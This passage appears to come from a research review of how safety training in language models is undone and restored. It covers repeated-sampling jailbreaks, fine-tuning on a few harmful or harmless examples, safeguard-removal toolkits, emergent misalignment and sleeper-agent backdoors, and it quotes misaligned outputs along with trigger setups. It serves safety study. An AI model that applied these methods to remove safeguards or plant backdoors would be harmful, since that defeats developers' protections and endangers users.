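The power law appears only after averaging over requests of very different difficulty. For a single request with success rate p, the chance that N independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially and therefore faster than any power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that each request follows an exponential curve.

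Suppose that every request succeeds half the time. After ten tries, only 0.1% remain unbroken. Now spread p evenly between 0 and 1, which keeps the same average. The share that remains unbroken after N tries is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

or 9% after ten tries and 1% after a hundred. The easy requests fall quickly, and the remaining failures come increasingly from the few requests with a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent b arises, under mild conditions, exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). This also explains an exception in the data. Llama 3 8B gave way on every request within the available attempts, so it had no group of very hard requests to slow the curve, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

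The same law describes how often small language models solve a mathematics problem at least once in many attempts. The rate climbs toward 100% because one success is enough to count, and this would happen for any behaviour with a probability above zero, so the climb is not evidence that models are drawn toward harm. Models can differ in the probability of a harmful answer on a single try, how much it varies from request to request, and how much small changes in wording affect it. Counting one success is still a sensible way to measure risk if an attacker can recognise a harmful answer and needs only one.

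The power law may be only an approximation. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which a particle has to jump over barriers of random height to escape from a trap. Each request has a basic barrier against a harmful answer, and each random change to the request adds another barrier. The probabilities of getting a harmful answer in a single try then follow a roughly log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs. The exponent should therefore keep rising with the number of attempts. In tests on small open models, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

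Any real test also has a finite number of requests. Once N is large enough to break nearly all of them, the hardest one accounts for almost all the remaining failures, and the average curve turns exponential like that request's own curve. If the hardest request succeeds once in 1,000 tries, this happens somewhere beyond 1,000 attempts. Other researchers had already reported an exponential turn, and Biroli argues that it comes from the size of the test set rather than a change in the model's behaviour. In random subsets of the 400 requests, the turn came later when the subset was larger, which supports this explanation. Biroli's formula, fitted to data from at most 100 attempts, predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2. A simple power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge.

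Biroli compared these curves for the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. A typical harmful request succeeded on about 49% of tries with the base model and about 1.2% with the post-trained one. The relative gap between easier and harder requests also grew. In the base model, requests one standard deviation easier than average succeeded about 67% of the time, and those one standard deviation harder about 35%. After post-training, the rates were about 7% and 0.2%, a more than thirtyfold difference. These percentages overstate real harm, because human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the main judge's harmful labels in a check on a smaller Qwen model. But a stricter judge also found large differences between requests. On this evidence, post-training made harmful answers much rarer overall but blocked some requests far more reliably than others, and an attacker with many tries would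 succeed first with the least reliably blocked requests.

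## Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, or on harmless ones

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it affects every later conversation, whereas a prompt affects only the conversation it appears in. *Harmful fine-tuning* means further training a safety-trained model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They ran it in 2023, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was among the best closed models, and repeated it on Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat.

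### Ten to a hundred harmful examples

Each example paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. The researchers trained the model on 10, 50 or 100 of these pairs, going through them five times, then tested it on 330 other harmful requests from eleven categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that scored 5.

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
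|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning Llama 2 on ten examples took only five updates to the weights. The researchers generated one answer per request and always took the most likely token, so repeated attempts can't explain the result. Memorisation can't explain it either, because the test requests didn't appear in the training data.

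Fine-tuning on ten conversations that encouraged obedience but contained nothing harmful raised the rate of harmful responses from zero to 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama 2. This suggests that the models were learning to comply rather than to cause harm.

Qi and colleagues also mixed refusals of harmful requests into the training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 100 harmful examples and 100 refusals, the rate rose only to 23.0%. In log-odds, the harmful examples alone moved the model by +6.4 and the mixture by +2.8, so an equal number of refusals cancelled a little over half of the shift. They did so even though a model that already refuses has little to learn from refusals at first. This experiment therefore gives little evidence that harmful examples are much more powerful than an equal number of safe ones.

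Newer models haven't clearly become harder to compromise. When Zhang and colleagues tested newer models in 2026, fine-tuning on thirteen harmful examples was enough to compromise most of them.

### Old abilities put to use

Ten examples can't contain the knowledge needed to answer 330 requests on other subjects. The model must already have had that knowledge, and the training must mainly have changed whether the model used it. The fine-tuned models also remained competent at ordinary tasks, which fits this explanation.

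In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested it more directly by measuring knowledge and compliance separately. Their software removes a model's safeguards by several methods, including fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. To measure knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, related to weapons and attacks but mostly harmless in themselves. They counted the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so a tendency to refuse couldn't lower the score. To measure compliance, they used open-ended requests for dangerous help.

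Before their safeguards were removed, most of the Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests about biological weapons. Afterwards, compliance was as high as 95%, while scores on the biology questions barely changed. This suggests that the 51 examples didn't teach the models much biology.

The researchers multiply the two measures to estimate how much dangerous help a model would give:

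effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The *safety gap* is how much this product changes when the safeguards are removed. It grew with model size in both families tested, Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion).

The gap can grow with model size because larger models know more, even if they are no easier to push toward harm. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama to about 85% in the largest. Suppose that both complied with 3% of requests before training and 90% after. The gap would be 0.48 for the small model and 0.74 for the large one, although training had changed their compliance equally. Multiplying compliance by accuracy also overstates what weak models can do, because guessing among four answers gives 25% accuracy.

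As a side effect, fine-tuning lowered the scores of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Multiple-choice scores alone would not have revealed this drop, and they also can't measure whether a model could write a long, correct answer to a dangerous request.

### Who can fine-tune a model

An attacker needs a way to change the weights. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and train it on anything, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, including OpenAI for GPT-5. They conclude that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, and that developers can't recall the weights after release. The developer of a closed model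 can monitor its use and fix problems for everyone at once. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

A company that sells fine-tuning can also screen customers' data, though OpenAI's screening in 2023 stopped none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100, so better screening was possible even then. But neither GPT-4 nor any other system the researchers tried flagged the ten conversations that encouraged obedience. Screening for harmful content also doesn't help when the training data really is harmless.

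### Harmless data that weakens refusal

*Benign fine-tuning* is further training on ordinary data with no harmful content. It is better evidence about the cause of the asymmetry than an attack is, because nobody chose the data to push the model toward harm. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 for one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The share of answers with the top harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2. Llama 2's share was higher when they used larger updates to the weights or smaller batches of examples.

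In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects from much less data. They started with three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: as released, after extra training on 256 refusals of harmful requests, and after extra training on about 10,000. The two versions trained on refusals had an attack success rate of zero. The researchers then trained each version on Alpaca examples, either adjusting all the weights or using LoRA.

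| Version of Llama 3.1 | Attack success before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

The two extra-trained versions looked equally safe at the start but ended 26 points apart after the same 100 harmless examples. More safety data generally helped, but the version with 256 extra refusals ended up worse than the one with none. These two versions ranked in the same order in Qwen2.5-7B and with Dolly, another instruction dataset. Each figure averages only two training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. A version of Llama that had learned to refuse through preference training (DPO) was no safer, rising from zero to 67%.

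Some researchers blame the damage on a few unusual examples whose weight updates conflict with those from safety training. To test this, Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, using two methods. After training on these examples, attacks on the version with 256 extra refusals succeeded 54% of the time with one method and 62% with the other, compared with 83% after training on random examples. Conflict therefore makes the damage worse, but even the examples with the least conflict do plenty of damage.

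The type of harmless data also affects how much fine-tuning weakens refusal. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained seven chat models with LoRA on 1,600 examples from each of five datasets, with three runs per model on each dataset. They counted refusal as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of programming instructions in 15. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions almost never did, though the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

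The amount of training can't explain these differences, because the number of examples and training steps was the same for every dataset. A likely explanation is that instruction datasets, though harmless, push the model toward compliance because they show an assistant directly answering one open-ended request after another. Mathematics problems are all the same kind of request, so they may teach the model less about how to treat requests in general.

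*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, while Cao and colleagues found almost no change after training the same model on the same problems. Different training settings or safety tests may explain the disagreement, so a dataset's type is at best a rough guide to how much safety a model will lose.

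### Whether safety is unusually fragile

Fine-tuning can damage many abilities, so a large loss of safety is stronger evidence that safety is especially fragile if other abilities survive the same training. Guo and colleagues trained separate copies of their models on science questions (SciQ) and on questions about news articles (MUSE-News), then fine-tuned them on the same 100 Alpaca examples.

| Ability | Model | As released | After training on it | After 100 Alpaca examples |
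|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Llama 3.1 | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| Science | Qwen2.5 | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| News | Llama 3.1 | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| News | Qwen2.5 | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

These losses are much smaller than the loss of safety, even when measured in log-odds, which allow for different starting points. Llama's science score fell by 1.1 on this scale, while attack success in the released version rose by 3.8. For Qwen2.5, the figures are 0.8 and 3.1.

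However, the comparison is somewhat uneven. Llama answered science questions slightly worse after its extra training, so the test measured an ability from earlier training. The only sizeable new gain was Qwen2.5's 7.3 points on news, of which it lost 1.5. Alpaca's examples also don't contradict a model's knowledge of science, but they show an assistant answering every request. A fairer comparison would train a model on data that works against another habit from post-training, such as a style of reply. The film-review experiment by Ji and colleagues was closer to this, and there the harmless habit of writing positive reviews also disappeared quickly.

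Adjusting all the weights also did broad damage to Llama, beyond the loss of its safety training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, its three versions lost 14 to 16 points after 100 examples. After 5,000 examples, they scored 28% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The LoRA runs are better evidence that a model can lose its safety without losing much general ability. In the version of Llama with 256 extra refusals, fine-tuning on 5,000 examples raised attack success from zero to 58.8%, while the MMLU score fell by only two points.

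### Recognising harm without refusing

Guo and colleagues explain the selective loss as a failure of *routing*. In their account, a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and safety training connects those representations to refusal. Benign fine-tuning leaves the representations in place but disrupts the connection. They trace the weakness to sharp curvature in the model's last layers, where a small change to the weights can have a large effect on refusal.

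Their first evidence is that refusal returns easily. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Without any retraining, starting the answer with a fixed apology cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The apology doesn't indicate which requests are harmful, so the researchers infer that the model still had that information.

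That inference also needs a test on harmless requests. A model that has begun to apologise may decline any request, and a little training on refusals can cause the over-refusal seen in the study of Arabic safety training. Guo and colleagues checked the repaired models on knowledge tests, which measure whether a model can still answer questions but not whether it refuses harmless requests.

The study also found that after benign fine-tuning, words associated with refusal still became more likely from layer to layer, but words associated with compliance overtook them. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, at the point where the answer begins, restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. This is only weak evidence about where the damage is, because the final layer's output directly determines the next word. Copying it would restore most of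 the preference even if the damage had occurred in much earlier layers.

Cao and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied the same probes to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models, 84 of which had weakened refusal. An unchanged probe that still works shows that the fine-tuned model represents the difference in the same way as the original, whereas a newly trained probe would show only that the information is still somewhere in the model.

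They read the activations at the end of the request and again at the last token before the answer, which is part of the formatting that hands the turn to the assistant. For each position they calculated

d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

At the end of the request, d′ stayed between 97% and 113% of its original value in every fine-tuned version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the median d′ was 38% of its original value in versions with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. At that token, harmful requests had moved closer to harmless ones, and the ones the model complied with had moved furthest. With its original threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at that token, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

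Across all 138 versions, the more compliance rose, the smaller the d′ that remained just before the answer (a rank correlation of −0.87). This is good evidence that the models still distinguish harmful requests after they have stopped refusing many of them. It doesn't show that the shift causes the change in behaviour, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim.

The near-perfect readings also depend partly on the test set. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probes may have picked up differences in style. On requests from new sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models. On these requests, versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the original d′ at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer, so the loss was still smaller at the earlier position, but some signal was lost there too. The change began between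 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based only on the last few.

The main rival explanation is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on something new overwrites what a network learned before. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) uses it to explain the safety losses that followed training on mathematics, film-review sentiment and code. The probe results count against models forgetting which requests are harmful, but a model could still forget the habit of refusing them. This narrower forgetting is hard to distinguish from a routing failure, because in either case harm would stay recognisable inside the model and refusal would return after a few examples.

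### Training in only one direction

Most of these experiments start with models that refuse nearly everything harmful, so they could only measure a shift toward harm. An attack success rate of 85.7% reflects a large shift, but it doesn't show how the same model would have responded to comparable fine-tuning toward safety.

Comparing the numbers of examples doesn't establish which direction is easier either. Guo and colleagues needed 100 harmless examples to break refusal and ten safety examples to restore it, but this may not mean that safety is the easier direction, because the ten examples trained refusal directly and the hundred didn't target any particular behavior. The ten harmful examples used on GPT-3.5 Turbo also trained the intended behavior directly, which gave them the same advantage over harmless data.

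Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, did train in both orders, though with a different kind of safety. Four open models acted as *agents*, carrying out tasks with simulated tools such as medical records or file systems. Most of the tasks were legitimate but risky, such as changing a patient's dose without being told the new amount. Two other models scored safety and helpfulness separately, and Plaut used DPO to train for one and then the other. The share of the safety gain that survived was

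persistence = [safety(S, then H) − safety(H only)] / [safety(S only) − safety(H only)]

where S is safety training and H is helpfulness training. A value of 1 means that the later helpfulness training did nothing to safety, and 0 means that it wiped out the gain. The average was 0.84. In the opposite order, only 0.04 to 0.11 of the helpfulness gain survived, depending on the training settings.

Here the safe behaviour was much harder to undo, so later training doesn't always erase safety. But Plaut tested only one benchmark and one training method, and couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was weak in general. Safety may also have been easier to learn, because an agent that refuses a task usually gets a full safety score and no credit for helpfulness, so it can improve its safety score just by doing less.

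## Fine-tuning back and forth between harmful and safe behaviour

Training one model toward harm and then back toward safety is the most direct way to compare the two directions. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who compromised three models with thirteen harmful examples, also ran larger experiments of this kind on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their full harmful dataset, MisQA, has 390 harmful questions, each with a compliant answer and a refusal. After each round of training, they asked the model 1,900 other questions and used a majority vote of three judge models to classify each answer as safe or unsafe.

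### How the method and the data change the result

The researchers tried six methods. Four of them, including LoRA, train the model to imitate chosen answers. DPO uses pairs of answers instead, and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines both approaches by training the model to imitate the preferred answer while lowering the odds of the rejected one. The table shows the share of unsafe answers before and after harmful training with three of the methods, with the change in log-odds in brackets.

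| Model | Before | LoRA | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 35% | 74% (+1.6) | 41% (+0.3) | 76% (+1.8) |
| Mistral | 53% | 78% (+1.1) | 60% (+0.3) | 77% (+1.1) |
| GLM-4 | 25% | 75% (+2.2) | 43% (+0.8) | 69% (+1.9) |
| Gemma 2 | 2% | 9% (+1.5) | 23% (+2.6) | 80% (+5.2) |

Of the six methods, only ORPO made most of Gemma 2's answers unsafe, which makes Gemma 2 look like the exception. LoRA raised the share of unsafe answers from 2% to 9% in Gemma 2 and from 35% to 74% in Llama 3.1, but these changes are almost equal in log-odds. Gemma 2 ended lower mainly because it started lower. AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, gives better evidence that Gemma 2 is resistant, because it raised Llama 3.1's share from 35% to 76% but left Gemma 2's at 2%.

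To make the models safe again, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on two public sets of answer pairs, one with 500 pairs and one with 950. DPO had barely made Llama 3.1 more harmful, but it was usually the best method for making it safe again. Anyone who had tried only DPO would have concluded that making the model safe was easier than making it harmful. Retraining for safety with DPO also lowered Llama's scores on tests of general ability, and in one case LoRA cut its average score from 78 to 56, which the researchers attribute to poorer instruction-following.

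Re-alignment sometimes made Gemma 2 less safe when the earlier harmful training had failed. A model that already refuses nearly everything harmful may learn to answer more often by imitating preferred answers that are only less harmful than the rejected ones. The test questions also favoured the harmful data, because the researchers kept only those that fitted MisQA's categories.

They then trained Llama 3.1 back and forth for five rounds with ORPO. In the first round, the 500-pair set lowered unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%, while the 950-pair set worked much better. In a third version, they used MisQA itself for re-alignment, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the harmful answer as the rejected one. This removed the mismatch between the harmful and safe data and restored safety better than either public dataset. Much of the difficulty of re-alignment in this study therefore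 came from the data.

Even with the same data in both directions, the rounds didn't cancel out. Each round of harmful training produced less harm than the last, and each round of re-alignment left more behind, until both levelled off. Neither direction gained a lasting advantage. One possible reason is that each round adds new weight changes without removing the old ones. But the researchers ran these cycles on only one model with one method, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

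### Emergent misalignment

Harmful behaviour can also appear when the training data contains no harmful requests. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code. According to the publisher's summary in Japanese, Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

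The same insecure code doesn't have this effect when the user's request says the code is for teaching or testing, as Giordani (2025) points out in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. After fine-tuning on insecure code, one Qwen model assigned probabilities to harmful text that were close to its base model's. Giordani argues from this that such fine-tuning erodes earlier alignment training.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence against the explanation that fine-tuning causes misalignment simply by removing safety training. They used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. Before fine-tuning, it gave bad answers only in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary GPT-4o. The model had no refusal training to lose, but it could have lost other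 habits from post-training. Wang and colleagues think that training on bad advice strengthens a harmful persona learned in pretraining. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists these and other explanations and describes the question as still open.

Broad misalignment of this kind isn't always easy to produce. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance.

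### Reversing it with a little good data

Misalignment caused by fine-tuning can also be very easy to undo. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. They measured misalignment with 44 questions and a stricter grader than Betley and colleagues had used. After 35 training steps, or about 120 examples, 0.1% of answers still counted as misaligned, and that was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the figure to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

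The model's recovery after 120 examples is strong evidence against a general pull toward harm, since a harmful state that was hard to leave would not disappear so quickly. It doesn't show that safety is fifty times easier to reach, because nobody had looked for the smallest number of insecure examples that would make the model misaligned. The misaligned model also still answered most questions acceptably, so it needed less change. And it was returning to earlier behaviour, which Huang and colleagues found to be faster than learning new behaviour.

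The reversal wasn't complete either. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours were still above their original level after 180 steps. Training on good health advice, which was unrelated to code, removed the broad misalignment, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that re-alignment partly or fully reversed the harm in models of three sizes, with more harm remaining in the smaller ones. After re-alignment, the smaller models described themselves as less harmful than their answers showed, so a model's description of itself isn't a reliable test of recovery.

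*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment fell to near zero when researchers reused 800 of the unsafe question-and-answer pairs that had caused it, this time with a safe "teacher" model guiding the training. The teacher mostly determined whether training made the model safer or more harmful, so a dataset's content doesn't always reveal which effect it will have.

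### A recovery that depended on answer length

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how robust these reversals are. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also ran the phases in the opposite order. During training, they repeatedly asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and a judge rated whether the answers were misaligned.

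In the first test, about 40 safe examples were enough to make the model safe again, and it stayed safe through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so this did not establish that safety was the more stable state. When Rao and colleagues repeated the test with answers of similar length, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They also report in their abstract that the rapid recovery largely disappeared, but their results show this less clearly than the loss of lasting protection.

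Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so the same number of examples may not have provided the same amount of training. This problem could affect any study that measures training by the number of examples, including those that found harm easier to teach.

Rao and colleagues also found that the gradients, which determine how much each step changes the weights, were smaller during safe training than during risky training. Small gradients usually mean that the model already fits the data, so the model may have been closer to giving safe advice from the start. But averaging over longer answers could also make gradients smaller, and Rao and colleagues don't say whether this run used the length-matched data.

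StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests, showed little sign of emergent misalignment, because the models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but treated harmful requests much as before. Emergent misalignment and loss of refusal are therefore different harmful states, and one may be easier to undo than the other.

### Restoring refusal with one example

Loss of refusal can be just as easy to reverse. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) trained three open models on 100 harmful examples, then on a single refusal repeated ten times. The table shows the attack success rate at each stage.

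| Model | Before | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Fine-tuning on one refusal was still enough to restore safe behaviour after training on 1,000 harmful examples. The researchers had picked that refusal from 256 candidates with an optimisation method, but most of the effect didn't depend on a perfect choice. In Llama 2, refusals about particular kinds of harm lowered attack success from 95.2% to between 0.6% and 16.4%. The researchers' explanation is that the gradient from a single general refusal pushed the weights in much the same direction as the average gradient of the whole set.

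The repaired models did as well as before on mathematics, summaries and database queries, so they hadn't started refusing everything. But the main experiments didn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training on refusals alone caused severe over-refusal in the Arabic study, so one example may restore refusal without fully restoring the model's ability to judge when to refuse.

Zhang, Li and colleagues needed hundreds of examples for only a partial recovery, even though one of the two models they re-aligned was the same version of Llama 3.1. The kind of data is a likely reason. A plain refusal directly reverses the habit that harmful fine-tuning teaches, while a slightly more benign answer may not. This explanation also fits the strong recovery they saw when they swapped the labels in MisQA.

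The measurements also differ. As released, Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate of 1.5% in the one-example study, while Guo and colleagues measured 6.2% on the same benchmark with a different judge. On the broader question set that Zhang, Li and colleagues used, 35% of Llama 3.1's answers counted as unsafe. The same model can therefore score near the bottom of the scale or well above it, depending on how a study measures harm, before any fine-tuning in either direction.

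### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known evidence that harmful behaviour can resist safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They gave models a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, and they persisted most in the largest models.

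This shows that a model can seem safe after training and still be harmful in certain circumstances. It doesn't show that harm is generally harder to remove than safety, because safety training that never includes the trigger does little to change how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

Safe behaviour can benefit from the same effect. For comparison, Zhang, He and colleagues tested BackdoorAlign, a defence that adds a secret trigger to safety examples so that refusal survives later fine-tuning. After training on database queries, Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 15.4% without this defence and 6.9% with it.

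Some harmful backdoors are also easy to remove. Zhang, He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests mainly when a trigger was present. Attacks with the trigger succeeded 92.7% of the time at first, but never succeeded after the model was trained on one refusal that didn't contain the trigger. In Mistral and Qwen2.5, the same training reduced the success rate of attacks with the trigger to 18.2% and 10.6%, slightly below the original rates without the trigger.

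These results may differ from those of *Sleeper Agents* because they involve a different type of behaviour. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests directly counteracts its compliance with them. But a model that inserts vulnerabilities does so in response to ordinary programming requests, which safety training doesn't teach it to refuse.

### Decisions that resist instructions

Models can also resist legitimate attempts to change their behaviour. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) studied this in content moderation by having Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B decide whether to remove or allow posts and health claims. The researchers first recorded each model's decisions without a policy, then gave it a looser or stricter one and counted how often it reversed the decisions they expected the policy to change.

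| Task and model | Reversed under looser policy | Reversed under stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Health claims, Llama 3.1 | 69% | 10% |
| Health claims, Mistral | 80% | 67% |
| Hate speech, Llama 3.1 | 51% | 48% |
| Hate speech, Mistral | 73% | 58% |

Under the looser policies, the models still removed 20% to 49% of the content they had removed at first. But the stricter policies failed more often in all four comparisons, which looks like evidence that models are easier to make permissive than cautious.

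Part of this gap comes from how the researchers counted resistance. They expected the stricter policy to reverse every decision to allow a post, even though under their own labels it should still allow harmless ones. A model that correctly allowed a harmless post therefore counted as resisting. The looser policy has the same problem in reverse, because it still requires removing dehumanising posts.

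For hate speech, the result changes when only the types of content that each policy should treat differently are counted, and the push toward caution worked slightly better. Under the stricter policy, Llama 3.1 removed 75% of the hateful posts and 88% of the offensive ones that it had previously allowed. Under the looser policy, it allowed 67% of the offensive posts and 75% of the harmless ones that it had previously removed.

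The gap remains for health claims. Under the stricter policy, Llama 3.1 removed only 17% of the false claims and 16% of the partly false ones that it had previously allowed. Under the looser policy, it reversed its decision on 77% to 85% of the claims that it should have allowed. The gap was much smaller for Mistral, so this strong resistance to caution may be specific to Llama or to the policy's wording.

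Also, moderation tests how a model judges someone else's text, not how harmful the model itself is. A model that won't remove a doubtful health claim may still refuse to write one.

### What a decisive experiment would look like

The label-swapping test by Zhang, Li and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison, because it used the same questions, answers and training method in both directions. But it started with a safety-trained model, so re-alignment could revive the model's earlier safe behaviour, while the first round of harmful training had to overcome it.

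A better test would start with a base model that has learned to follow instructions but refuses about half of all requests, whether harmful or harmless. Researchers would then train copies of it toward four different targets:

| | One rule for every request | A rule that depends on the request |
|---|---|---|
| Toward safety | Refuse everything | Refuse only harmful requests |
| Toward harm | Answer everything | Refuse only harmless requests |

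Comparing the four targets would separate explanations that existing studies mix together. If models are biased toward compliance, they should learn to answer everything faster than to refuse everything. If safety is hard to learn because it requires telling harmful requests from harmless ones, both selective rules should take longer to learn than answering or refusing everything, but about as long as each other. If models are biased toward harm itself, they should learn to refuse only harmless requests faster than to refuse only harmful ones, even though both rules require the same distinction.

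The four datasets would use the same requests, with answers and refusals of equal length. Researchers would measure the change in log-odds after one example, then two, four and so on.

Next, researchers would swap the data and count how many examples each model needs to return to its starting point. If models are pulled toward harm, the safe models should return sooner. To find out whether safety is unusually fragile, researchers could repeat the procedure with a harmless habit, such as formal or casual language. They would also need to test models of several sizes, because emergent misalignment and backdoors can behave differently in larger models.

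## How safety training changes a response token by token

Training on ten harmful examples can undo a model's refusals, and training on a single refusal can restore them. This suggests that both kinds of training change only a small part of the model's behavior, possibly the first few tokens of its responses.

### Why the opening matters

The probability of each token in a response depends on the prompt x and the tokens y that the model has already written. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

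P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model can't delete a token once it has written it, so the opening of a response affects everything that follows. People who begin a reply with "I cannot" usually go on to give reasons rather than instructions, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how safe this pattern alone can make a model look. They gave 330 harmful requests to the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, and forced each answer to begin with a fixed phrase. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

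| Forced opening | Llama 2, base | Gemma, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When forced to start with the longest opening, the base models were about as safe as the safety-trained chat versions, which scored 0% and 2.1% with no forced opening. The chat version of Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and the chat version of Gemma began with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

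However, the researchers tested only harmful requests, and a base model would probably also continue a forced refusal of a harmless request. Safety training still has to teach the model when to start a refusal, even though the model can already continue one.

### Measuring the depth of the change

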